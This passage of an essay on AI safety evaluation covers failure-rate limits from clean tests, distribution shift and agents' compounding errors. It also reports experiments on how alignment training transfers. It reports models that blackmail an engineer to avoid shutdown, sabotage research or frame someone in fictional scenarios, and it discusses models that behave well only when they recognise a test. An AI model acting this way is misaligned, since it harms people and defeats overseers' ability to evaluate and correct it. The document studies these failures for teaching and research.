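This drops below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about 0.1 percent, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this limit.

If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, failures can be at most ten times as common in use, which raises the limit to 1 percent. This is the weight-ratio inequality with $C = 1/10$. If some inputs cannot occur in testing, the developer has to add the share of use they make up to the limit, since the model might fail on all of them.

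| Assumption about real use | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as the tests | 0.1% |
| No kind of input more than ten times as common as in the tests | 1% |
| As in the previous row, but 2% of inputs could never occur in the tests | 3% |
| An unknown share of inputs could never occur in the tests | None |

The assumption in the second row is stronger than it looks. Medical questions might be equally common in testing and in use, but if the dangerous ones are a hundred times as common in use, the 1 percent limit does not follow. The kinds of input must be defined narrowly enough to rule this out, and estimating a ratio for every narrow kind requires very large samples.

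A response that is acceptable in testing must also be acceptable in use, but a command that deletes files may be harmless in a test environment and disastrous on a company's server. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that inputs can look familiar even though the right answer to them has changed.

The tests must also be independent and new to the model. A developer learns much less from 3,000 rewordings of ten scenarios than from 3,000 separate scenarios. If the developer trains the model on the tests until it passes, the result no longer measures how often the model fails on new ones.

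A developer can avoid any assumption about the shift by drawing 3,000 random responses from real use and having people judge them. If all are acceptable, the limit is again 0.1 percent, as long as the pattern of use stays the same. But the developer must first release the model, at least to some users, and the judges must be able to recognise a failure.

### Rare failures, agents and models that recognise tests

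Even a valid limit on the failure rate may not settle whether a model is safe. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 1,000 failures daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are bad recipes, but not if they are help with weapons. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, drawn from the same distribution as real use, or 30 million if some inputs may be ten times as common in use as in the tests.

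The limit also concerns average error, which can be low even if a model fails on a rare kind of input, and the tests may not include such inputs. If one request in 100,000 is of a certain kind, there is a 97 percent chance that 3,000 random tests will include none of that kind.

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) covers unforeseeable risks using the concepts of tail events and black swans, which are roughly events that are very rare or that nobody expected. These concepts are a better starting point for catastrophic risks than average error, although on their own they do not provide an upper limit on how often such events happen.

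Testers can look for rare failures on purpose instead of sampling at random. A single failure then proves there is a problem. But if they find none, they cannot calculate a failure rate as in the 3,000-test example, because their inputs are not a random sample.

The assumption of a fixed target distribution does not fit agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a system's own actions can change the situations it meets, so one mistake may lead it into situations the tests did not cover. Small failure rates also accumulate. If each step fails independently 0.1 percent of the time, a task with 200 steps goes wrong about 18 percent of the time.

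According to the same paper, a larger distance between distributions does not in general mean a higher risk of catastrophe. This fits the earlier examples in which the same divergence occurred with very different target errors.

In *Call for suggestions*, an online discussion about planning an AI safety course, one participant wanted the course to cover why models might be able to tell evaluation from deployment and behave differently. In the theory, any clue that an input is a test is part of that input. If every test contains such a clue and no real input does, the two domains do not overlap, and 3,000 tests without a failure put no limit on failures in deployment.

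More realistic tests should help. The developer could measure progress by training a classifier to distinguish tests from real use. But, as with the interleaved points, the result depends on the class of rules the classifier can compute, and the model under test may be able to compute others.

Rosenfeld and Garg set aside the worst case because nobody chooses real labels to defeat a particular classifier. This argument is much weaker for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because such a model fails exactly where tests give no information.

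### How far alignment training carries over

The impossibility theorems do not show how well training usually carries over to new situations, so researchers have to measure this by experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude language models in fictional scenarios where a model can advance its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes acted unethically. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, but in the scenarios they acted through software tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the problem to this difference.

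Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on several alternative datasets, then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | About 30 million | 3% |
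| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset is the least like the tests. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model only advises the user, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and has to act. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour.

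The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit the company's written principles for the model, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that differed from the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from that training.

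These results count against the intuition that training data should resemble the situations people worry about. They are consistent with the theory, in which transfer can succeed even when the distance between domains is large. However, they do not show how to verify behaviour on untested inputs. Kutasov and colleagues found out that the advice had worked by scoring the model's behaviour in the new situations, so they had what the theory calls target labels.

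In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide an experimental parallel to the two indistinguishable tasks. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents that discuss how the model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on those documents. The alignment examples alone did not determine how the models would generalise, but developers could influence it through the documents.

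In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI investigate whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations can also improve behaviour outside the training distribution.

### Arguments for and against teaching the link

These experiments are also a good reason not to spend much of a safety course on the theorems. Kutasov and colleagues made progress by trying many datasets rather than calculating a divergence, and no theorem predicted that the advice would work. A large pretrained model has processed such varied text that it is hard to say what its source domain is or which inputs lie outside it. Its class of rules is so flexible that a bound based on the VC dimension is useless. The theorems also cover every possible labelling, however implausible. A student who remembers only the word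 "impossible" might conclude that improving alignment training is pointless.

However, the example of the two models and the hidden phrase takes only a few minutes to explain and doesn't require neural networks or the VC dimension. It corrects the natural mistake of treating a long series of clean tests as verification. It also helps students decide what to do next. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two models, but judging responses from real use or examining the models' internals might.

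The case for including the full bound is weaker, because developers of general-purpose models can rarely specify H or the target distribution. The idea behind λ is still useful because it leads students to ask whether any single model could behave well both in testing and in use.

A lecturer could teach the essentials in an ordinary class on evaluation by setting the 3,000 tests and the hidden phrase as exercises. For each one, students would state their assumptions about real use and what observation, if any, could prove those assumptions wrong.
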